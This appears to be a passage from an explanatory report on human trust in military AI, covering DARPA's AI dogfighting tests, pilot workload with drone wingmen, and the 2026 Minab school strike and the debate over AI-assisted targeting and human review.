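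The human experts' choices did not change detectably with the weapon's accuracy or its crew's training, although 48 teams may have been too few to reveal a modest effect. GPT-3.5's choices did change with the crew's training, so an analyst who had only the simulation might have concluded that officers consider crew training when deciding how to use such a weapon.

Lamparth and colleagues expected later models to produce better discussions, but doubted that further training would make their strategic preferences predictable. Current models are far more capable, so learning how closely they match experts would require repeating the comparison.

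### How accurate does a human model have to be?

The National Research Council's panel thought models of soldiers would be useful only if they were "precisely tailored to the demands of a given task and situation". *Methodological Issues and Approaches* gives a good reason for this. A real tank driver arrives with years of training and habits, and a model needs detail to replace them. Developers can start with written doctrine, but they also need to watch exercises because real units depart from it. The panel thought developers should use expert judgement to fill gaps only as a last resort, but found that they often used it first. It also found that few models of individual soldiers or units had been validated statistically.

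If every model needs this much work, few will be ready in time to influence a design. Markkula and Dogar argue that less work is needed because a model exists to make an interaction safe, effective and satisfying, so it has to be accurate only about behaviour that affects those outcomes. For example, a robot that helps someone make tea needs a good model of how people interpret its movements, but it doesn't need a good model of how they move their arms, as a robot that hands people plates would.

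This seems right and largely compatible with the panel's advice, because the task determines which behaviour matters. In the bomb search, people with a robot partner reacted to objects much more slowly than IMPRINT predicted, but they assessed about 24 objects, as many as people with a human partner did. The error therefore hardly mattered for the object count, but the same delay would be disastrous for an air-defence crew with ten seconds to decide.

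It is hard to know in advance which behaviour matters. Markkula and Dogar suggest starting with how people do the task together, and asking how far some part of their behaviour could be simplified before the outcome changed. Researchers can then remove that part from a model and rerun the simulation, or have people interact with machines that use different versions of the model. When one car follows another, a simple model of the driver ahead may be enough, but it must include the occasional late, hard braking of real drivers, or engineers will build an automated car that follows too closely. Changing lanes also involves signals, intentions and courtesy, and nobody yet knows which of these is most important to model.

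Rerunning a simulation can only show the importance of behaviour that someone has put into the model. Adams and DeLoach could not have learned by varying the robot's speed that people react more slowly beside a robot, because nothing in their model linked reaction time to the robot. Models that learn from recordings of people don't solve this problem. Markkula and Dogar point out that such a model may imitate people well on average, but it doesn't show which behaviour success depends on, so its developers can't tell whether it reproduces that behaviour accurately.

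Sometimes simple arithmetic can show which behaviour matters. In the invented Patriot example given earlier, the number of wrong tracks left depended heavily on how many of the computer's mistakes the crew caught. Anyone could have done that calculation before the system had any operators, and seen that the catch rate was the number to measure with real crews.

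## AI fighter pilots and drone wingmen

Simulated people can't show how much real pilots will trust an AI partner, so the US military has tried to measure this in flight. In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), in which software flies a dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft) while the pilot on board attends to the wider battle. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) presents the programme as a test of trust between pilots and AI, in preparation for drones that would fly beside crewed fighters. The Air Force has since ordered such drones into production.

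### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

ACE first drew wide attention in August 2020 with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest between AI agents from eight teams. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and won all five rounds. The simulator gave it an advantage by supplying its opponent's exact position at every moment. The agent also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise in real aircraft.

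A dogfight is more like chess than like Hanabi, because the agent has an opponent but no partner. A 5–0 win is therefore little evidence that the agent would be good to fly with. The agent also never had to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy, the decision that the Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews got wrong.

In December 2022, ACE agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. By September 2023, the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose which side won.

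Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That is fast for a test programme, but it complicates trust, because a pilot who watched the agent in the first few flights would have been judging a somewhat different machine by the last.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the agent to decide whether to launch weapons. His smooth ride was reasonable evidence that the agent could fly well, but it offered hardly any evidence about how the agent would choose targets.

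### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

A separate part of ACE studied the pilots. SoarTech, the company that led its first phase, described the programme's aim as increasing operators' trust in combat autonomy. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes an aim closer to calibrating that trust, so that pilots take over when the agent does something wrong and leave it alone when it is better at the job than they are.

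The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew test pilots in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. The test pilots were therefore trusting the safety pilot as well as the AI, since the safety pilot would presumably refuse an input that would crash the jet.

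DARPA looked to self-driving cars for one possible measure of trust, the distance travelled per disengagement, which is when the person takes over. Researchers also recorded where pilots pointed their heads and eyes, since a pilot who keeps checking on the agent presumably trusts it less than one who gets on with other work.

In a related experiment, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested such measures on nine pilots. The US Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the work and supplied the pilots. In nine short combat scenarios flown in a real aircraft, each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring a dogfighting agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload, task performance and any decision to disengage the agent.

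They concluded that disengagements, workload and how much pilots cross-checked the agent could all indicate trust in real time. They validated these indicators against conventional questionnaires, which have their own flaws, and their sample of nine test pilots was small and unusual. Still, the indicators are a clear improvement on asking pilots about trust after they land, because they can show when trust changed.

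Highland and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. The number of disengagements alone can't answer that question. Suppose an agent flies 100 manoeuvres, of which four are dangerous. A pilot who takes over in exactly those four and a pilot who takes over only in four safe ones both score 25 manoeuvres per disengagement, although the first has excellent trust resolution and the second might be killed. Eye movements are also ambiguous, since a pilot may look away from the agent because of well-founded trust, misplaced trust or overload.

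Researchers have since tried to change where pilots look. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment, partly funded by DARPA through ACE, in which pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent appeared to fly the aircraft, though its control was simulated. With an aid that helped them divide their attention, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload.

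That may be a success, but higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before, and pilots could do better at other tasks simply by watching the agent less. A follow-up should measure how many of the agent's mistakes pilots catch with and without the aid.

Pilots' spare attention also varies during a fight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a 2022 thesis from Iowa, aimed to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower workload while an AI flies. A pilot who can manage extra tasks on the way to a fight may have no attention to spare for them once it starts.

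### From passenger to quarterback

Air Force plans now centre on Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that would fly with crewed fighters. The first two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. (A Y in front of the name marks a prototype.) *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) lists possible jobs for CCA, including air strikes, jamming, reconnaissance and acting as decoys.

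In a flight test reported in October 2026, an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving an FQ-44 drone high-level directives rather than steering it (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The drone's software then has to work out how to carry them out. In November, several CCAs used Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly in formation and practise tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

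Air Force officers still describe the choice of target as a person's job. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, speaks of an individual "responsible for making lethal decisions", and Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps prepare the drones for service, mentions a button the pilot pushes "to say 'target'". Under this arrangement, called management by consent, the drone would need the pilot's approval to use weapons. The pilot would supervise most of its flying by setting goals and stepping in when something looked wrong.

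ACE's measures only partly apply to this arrangement. A pilot in the X-62A could feel every turn, had only one agent to watch and could take the controls. A pilot directing a CCA is in another aircraft and knows what the drone is doing mainly from a display. Instead of taking over, a pilot who distrusted the drone might send it a stream of detailed orders, which would use up the attention the drone was supposed to save.

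### How many drones can one pilot direct?

The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

Invented figures can illustrate the assumption about pilots' attention behind those numbers. Suppose flying the fighter, watching for threats and talking on the radio leave a pilot 40% of their attention for drones, or 24 seconds in each minute. In a harder phase of the fight, that falls to 20%.

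| Attention left for drones | Time per drone each minute, with 3 drones | Time per drone each minute, with 8 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 20% | 4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

If the pilot needs two seconds to find a drone on the display and remember what it was doing, a pilot with eight drones has one second left for each in the easier phase and none in the harder one. With three drones, the pilot has six seconds left for each in the easier phase and two in the harder one. These are averages, and several drones would probably need attention at once, for instance when an enemy fires.

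Designers can reduce the pilot's workload by letting the pilot give one order to the whole group. Giving orders then takes less time, but checking that all eight drones have interpreted an order correctly still takes longer than checking three. The earlier experiments with rescue drones and Tomahawk missiles don't establish how many drones a fighter pilot can manage, because the participants weren't also flying a fighter.

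Cropsey told a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the mental load on operators generally was already overwhelming. Trevithick reports that the general also warned that people could face more data than they can handle once the Air Force has connected everything. Cropsey wants to make a complex battle simple for the user, as a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen.

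Most people would want a simple display in a cockpit, but a simple display has to leave things out. The *Gettysburg*'s crew made their mistake because they believed their picture of the sky was complete. A display for drone wingmen would need to show when a drone's sensors or data link had failed, and someone would have to check that busy pilots noticed. Trevithick writes that designers have so far concentrated on hardware like touchscreen tablets, which a pilot may struggle to use in a hard turn.

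Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank, raised these concerns in 2022, arguing that CCAs' effectiveness would depend more on how well they worked with people than on their weapons and sensors. Losey quotes her advice that "Teaming must be built in from the very beginning", with operators involved early and not overwhelmed by their tasks.

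### Flight tests and plans at the end of 2026

The Air Force has ordered both designs into production. It wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

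In early December four prototypes, two of each design, flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the drones will join crewed fighters in a practice attack on enemy air power. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar drone first developed for Australia, took part in a large Pacific exercise earlier in the year but is not officially part of the CCA programme.

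The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, does much of the preparation for service. Bartlett, its director of operations, said in September that Emerald Flag would be small, but that such exercises are where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". Bartlett thought these lessons would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio works.

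Observers at Emerald Flag could also measure how long pilots take to notice that a drone has misunderstood an order, and how the pilots' own flying suffers as they direct more drones. The Air Force does not appear to have published such figures for ordinary squadron pilots. The published trust measurements come from specialised test flights with an agent in the pilot's own aircraft. Members of an experimental unit also soon know the drones much better than a typical pilot will.

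The Air Force ordered the drones before it had tried them with crewed fighters in a large exercise. Ordering early has some justification, because software and displays can change after delivery and squadrons can't practise with aircraft they don't have. The Air Force Research Laboratory studied most F-16 pilots' trust in the ground collision avoidance system only once squadrons had it. But that system needed no attention from the pilot in normal flight, whereas pilots have to direct the drones. If typical pilots can manage only three drones when planners had counted on eight, the Air Force will need either more crewed fighters to direct the same number of drones or drones that need less direction.

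### What would airmen's trust rest on?

In September 2026, officers, company executives and journalists debated whether airmen would trust AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that the Air Force's plans depend on that trust, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. On this view, trust comes partly from the institution, so a pilot is more likely to rely on a drone if commanders have stated when this is allowed.

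Others emphasise experience. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall, by then out of office, told a Mitchell Institute event in July, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". Kendall wanted more simulations and exercises, and Cropsey also wants people to make their mistakes in virtual settings first. Simulators have an advantage because instructors can make a drone fail as often as they like, but pilots would be well prepared for the real drone only if it failed in ways similar to the simulated one.

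Gaining experience also takes time, and the Air Force is trying to move quickly. In the foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink calls for an urgent move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole service. If new software arrives faster than pilots can get to know the old version, their experience will always be somewhat out of date.

Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, described trust as depending on evidence about the weapon. At a conference panel on defence against drones, reported by Barrett (2026) in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, he said that operators with only seconds to act must know that a directed-energy weapon will work, and then "they'll be able to push that button". "It's physics fact", he added. Physics can show that a beam will disable a drone, but not that the AI has targeted a hostile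 drone rather than a friendly one. Epirus also has a commercial interest in operators who don't hesitate.

Cropsey earlier proposed keeping AI's tasks narrow at first, arguing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess a machine if they have a fairly good intuition of what its results should look like. This is the most useful of these proposals for calibrating trust, since it gives people some grounds for doubting a particular answer. Keeping tasks narrow gets harder as drones take on more complicated tactics, and the approach still depends on the pilot having time to think about the answer.

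Kendall would eventually go further. The former secretary said in July that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, we should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Even people who agree would need to establish when AI is better. That requires comparing the AI alone, pilots alone and both together on cases that include civilians and friendly aircraft, and dogfights against a known opponent don't provide that data.

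The disagreement is partly about what "trust" should mean inside the Pentagon. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that if lawyers and compliance officers define it, money will go to explainability and human approval, mostly so that someone can be blamed when things go wrong. That risk is real, but a pilot who can see why a drone has labelled an aircraft hostile may also be more likely to catch a mistake. The experiments with students showed that whether explanations help people catch mistakes depends on the task.

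### Teammate, tool, dog or subordinate?

Shneiderman's worry about inflated expectations applies to "wingman" as much as to "teammate", since the word implies a partner who notices when the leader is in trouble and asks about orders that make no sense. Defenders of the teamwork idea, such as Penney, think it helps designers focus on the right problems, including communication and workload. Coordination training worked in the drone-crew experiment, which gives their view some support.

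Two papers propose other relationships between soldiers and machines. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should at first treat opaque AI systems roughly as handlers treat dogs. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that people command machines much as officers command subordinates. The table roughly outlines what each relationship implies.

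| The machine is a | Training concentrates on | Responsibility for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Its functions and limits, and when to switch it off | The user, or the maker if it was defective |
| Teammate | Practising together and predicting each other | Easily blurred, though only people can answer for it |
| Trained animal | Getting to know its behaviour through long joint practice | The handler who prepared and used it |
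| Subordinate | Stating aims, limits and acceptable risk clearly | The commander, even after delegating the task |

A handler can't see inside a dog's head, but learns from long practice what the dog can do and when it is unsure. Wood thinks people need a similar familiarity with AI in war, and that no list of "dos and don'ts" can provide it. Wood also uses the analogy to try to close the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is to blame when an autonomous system does something its user did not foresee. If a dog bites the wrong person, we don't usually conclude that nobody was responsible.

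Wood also wants people to specify which kind of trust they mean, and borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between trust in performance (whether a system is capable and reliable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). One targeting system might hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers made it hold back. Rating both on a single scale of trustworthiness hides this difference. Most of the measures used in ACE would hide it too, because they concern whether the pilot lets the agent carry on.

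Wood acknowledges that machines differ from animals. A handler usually works with a particular dog, whereas the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to pass control of CCAs back and forth during operations. Another difference is that a software update can change a drone's behavior overnight. But drones should be easier in one respect, because hundreds of them can run the same software. What a pilot learns from one should mostly apply to the rest until the next update.

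Hepworth and colleagues criticize "meaningful human control", a popular standard in debates on autonomous weapons. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They prefer mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose. In the Australian doctrine they use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, so would keep all three when delegating a task to a machine.

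Mission command is a good description of what a pilot with several CCAs would be trying to do. Researchers could test this by giving pilots and drones an order, changing the situation, and seeing whether the drones still do what the pilot meant. But officers trust subordinates after years of selection, shared training and examinations, and subordinates know that they will answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, answering "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

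These views differ less than their labels do. Wood expects people to eventually regard these systems as collaborators, and considers the handler's role a safer starting point. All of these views also leave people responsible for mistakes, which is fair only if they had the training, information and time to prevent them. A pilot with three seconds a minute for each of eight drones could end up in the same position as the Patriot tactical director of 2003, whether the Air Force called that pilot a teammate, a handler or a commander.

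## AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven. A fighter pilot with drone wingmen would approve only a few targets at a time. The US strikes that day hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. It is still unclear whether AI had any part in selecting the school, but the people who were supposed to catch wrong targets before a strike did not catch this one.

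### What Maven does and where people approve

The Maven Smart System is a command and intelligence program made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that Palantir later took over, according to Democracy Now! (2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven works. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and compare ways of striking each one, including the fuel and munitions required. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

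Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

People are involved at several points. For a fixed site such as a military base, analysts usually choose the target long before a war. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that goes back decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can have computer-vision software compare new and old satellite images for changes. A commander then decides whether to strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions another step, target vetting, which is optional and checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

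This is management by consent, which assumes that a human reviewer can catch a wrong target. To do that, the reviewer needs enough time to examine the target and information that would reveal the mistake. The reviewer also needs some independence, meaning grounds for a judgement that don't come from the recommendation itself, and the freedom to say no. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of whether its reviewers have the time, information and independence they need in a fast campaign.

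The pace of strikes in Iran gives some reason to doubt that reviewers had time to check each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month, though Democracy Now! cites an administration figure of 11,000 a few days later. Reviewers could have spent longer than 86 seconds on each target, because many people can review in parallel and analysts had prepared many of the targets years earlier. If 20 reviewers each worked ten hours on a list of 1,000, they would have 12 minutes per target, but nobody outside the military knows the real figure.

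### The strike and its victims

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, has collected dozens of accounts of the strike. At least two missiles hit the school at around 11.20 am. A teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute after the first. The staff had begun sending pupils home because the war had started, but many parents had not yet arrived. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries in the war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

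Casualty figures differ. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as its upper estimate. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Some early reports gave higher figures, such as the "at least 175" in Turse (2026), *Pentagon Report*. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because the group publishes the names and looks for independent sources for each one.

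The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump suggested that Iran had carried out the strike. But on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the incident "correlated with a US strike", and described the school as an active Revolutionary Guard base. AP (2026) found that the military had evidence about the strike almost immediately.

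### An old record and a missed note

Accounts of why the strike hit the school rely mostly on unnamed officials and agree that the error began with an outdated record. The school building had once been part of the base, and people familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that it was on a US target list. According to the Times, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

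Public evidence that the building was a school had existed for years. Satellite images reviewed by the broadcaster NPR show that it was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found coloured walls in images from 2018 and playground markings in images from the months before the strike. The school also had a website full of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business directory.

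The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that a US intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB either.

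Reviewers re-examined the building several times, but nobody updated the record. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), which relies on public reporting, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review would have made the entry look better supported, even if it added no new evidence. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries in 2003 may have given the same kind of false reassurance.

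The Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it should already have shown the walls and perhaps the playground, so its age alone can't explain the mistake. Someone either looked at the picture and saw what the label had led them to expect, or trusted the label and didn't look closely. Newer images might not have helped a reviewer working that way.

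### Were people or AI at fault?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said people had selected the base in advance as a "deliberate" target, whereas the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to enter what they knew in the database.

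Lawfare also published a piece that blamed the Pentagon rather than AI and cited earlier strikes on the wrong target. In Afghanistan, a US attack on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another US strike in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These strikes show that the US military can hit the wrong target without a language model.

In September a Bloomberg investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, complicated this picture. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is the fullest summary of it. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and the headline overstates the text, which presents AI as one cause among several. *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the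 Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists much the same causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI.

According to Erfan, Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the Minab file. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

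If both statements are accurate, some of the staff were relying on the software to check the intelligence, while the company that made it thought this was the military's job. This is nearly the reverse of Patriot, whose developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes. In both cases, people assumed there was a check, but nobody had tested whether it worked. Palantir has since enabled Maven to review the underlying intelligence again and flag errors that people missed. That doesn't prove the old version was defective, but it suggests that it was reasonable for the staff to want this check from the system.

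Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut another check, the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, by about 90%. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that these teams helped confirm that targets were military and drew up "no strike" lists that included schools. Erfan reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. A full team might have caught the mistake, since it would have been looking for schools rather than for a base, but it might also have consulted the same database and missed it.

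The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have put the school on the list years ago, and other people could have relied too much on AI to clean up the list in February. It is not publicly known whether Maven recommended the school, ranked it or merely displayed it. Claude's role is also disputed. The Decoder wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti described a tool that summarises documents. It is also not known whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the images, or whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

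The Pentagon's report could answer these questions. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and, lawmakers say, submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since, according to KEYT. In a July letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators asked for the complete report and a publishable version by 20 July. They didn't get it. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, and that the report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

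### Approving a target from the same record

The case matters for human-machine teams even if AI had nothing to do with choosing the school. Suppose a careful reviewer opens the file for the Minab compound, which describes a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. The coordinates match the database, the image matches the description, and such a facility is a legitimate target for the campaign. These details agree because they all come from the same record, so the reviewer could spend an hour on the file and still approve the strike.

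Suppose ten targets on a list are wrong because their records are out of date, and that a reviewer who checks the records against a recent photograph catches eight of them. Reviewers who have only the records can't catch any, however many reviewers are added.

| Who reviews the ten wrong targets | Wrong targets still approved |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with only the record | 10 |
| Three reviewers with only the record | 10 |
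| One reviewer with recent photographs | 2 |
| Two reviewers with recent photographs, working separately | 0.4 |
| Two reviewers, with recent photographs for only half the targets | 5.2 |

The second reviewer helps only where there is a recent photograph to check. In the last row, almost all the remaining errors are targets without one, so a third or fourth reviewer would hardly change the total. The figure of 0.4 is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that the two reviewers overlook different things. Two people with the same training would probably tend to miss the same details, such as a playground.

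Calling this automation bias is a little misleading, because the contrary evidence on Minab was on the internet and in an analyst's note, but perhaps not on the reviewer's screen. The captain of the *Gettysburg* was in a similar position, with a correct friendly reply on a console elsewhere in the ship. Training reviewers to be more sceptical of AI would do little to help unless they also had other sources to check and enough time to check them.

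### Experiments on AI advice about targets

When people can see the evidence on a screen, experiments can show how they weigh it against a machine's advice. The largest such experiment on a military identification task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser that the researchers described as more competent or less competent.

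People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how people used the advice.

An army that gives its staff a short introduction to a new AI tool might therefore move them from wariness to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and did not train anyone. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so the result can't show what a course would do. The participants were also members of the public with no experience of targeting.

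Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, said which it was, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as chance.

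The participants had only a fading memory of the marks and couldn't look at them again, so it was natural for them to give weight to a second opinion. A targeting officer normally has a file and can ask for more information. The results are most relevant to Minab where an officer's file contains only the disputed record, because that officer is not much better off than the participants were.

By contrast, the workers who used GPT-4o's answers and the students in one of Dzindolet's experiments relied on the machine too little, so designers of a targeting system can't assume that reviewers will trust it too much. The Recommender experiment is more directly worrying, because the Recommender's fuller display mainly made people readier to agree, and a neatly assembled target file might do the same.

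Studies of officers have so far concentrated on attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at two US war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended partly on human oversight. If a human reviewer reassures officers, it matters a lot whether the reviewer catches errors. But neither the survey nor the war game with national security experts gave participants a list of targets, some of them wrong, and recorded which ones they approved.

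### The argument in Congress and the case for AI

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The critics' point was about speed. A machine can produce targets faster than people can establish that they are genuine, and a person who can't keep up may go on approving them anyway. A rule that a human must approve each strike would be satisfied all the same. (The rules on human judgement over weapons come up in the next section.)

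Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, similarly told Albergotti that there will be a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". But he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. On this view, the software's speed is dangerous partly because so few experts are left to check its output.

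Albergotti uses the same facts to defend AI. He argues that a machine would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human-led process and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Some targeting specialists want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check seems to be the strongest argument for AI in targeting, because it would give reviewers the independent information they apparently lacked and wouldn't depend on a person staying alert through 900 targets.

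But it is an argument for using AI to find reasons to remove targets, rather than to find more targets, the use that made Maven famous. One program can include both kinds of software, and they can have opposite effects on the reviewer's workload. The checking software would also raise false alarms, because maps are often wrong and many military sites have a clinic or a shop nearby. A reviewer with 12 minutes per target could learn to ignore the alarms, as F-16 pilots did with ground warnings.

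AI's accuracy is also open to question. In Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to be a good guide to the current system. They also measure how well objects are recognised in images, which is a different skill from noticing that a record is out of date.

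Better accuracy might not reduce the number of wrong strikes if AI also increases the total number of strikes. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 targets a day, 2% of them wrong, and with AI it approves 1,000, 1% of them wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from two a day to ten. Albergotti, who is broadly optimistic about the technology, acknowledges that it could "make deadly errors at scale". Whether the extra strikes are worth it depends on what they achieve. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

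### Evidence that could settle it

Both sides make claims about what reviewers do, and the military could check most of them with data. Time per decision is the easiest figure to get, since Maven presumably records when a reviewer opens a file and when they approve it. If reviewers in Iran typically took 20 seconds, it would be hard to argue that they were checking the intelligence. Twenty minutes would be more reassuring, but only if reviewers spent it looking at something other than the original record, so the logs should also record which sources they opened.

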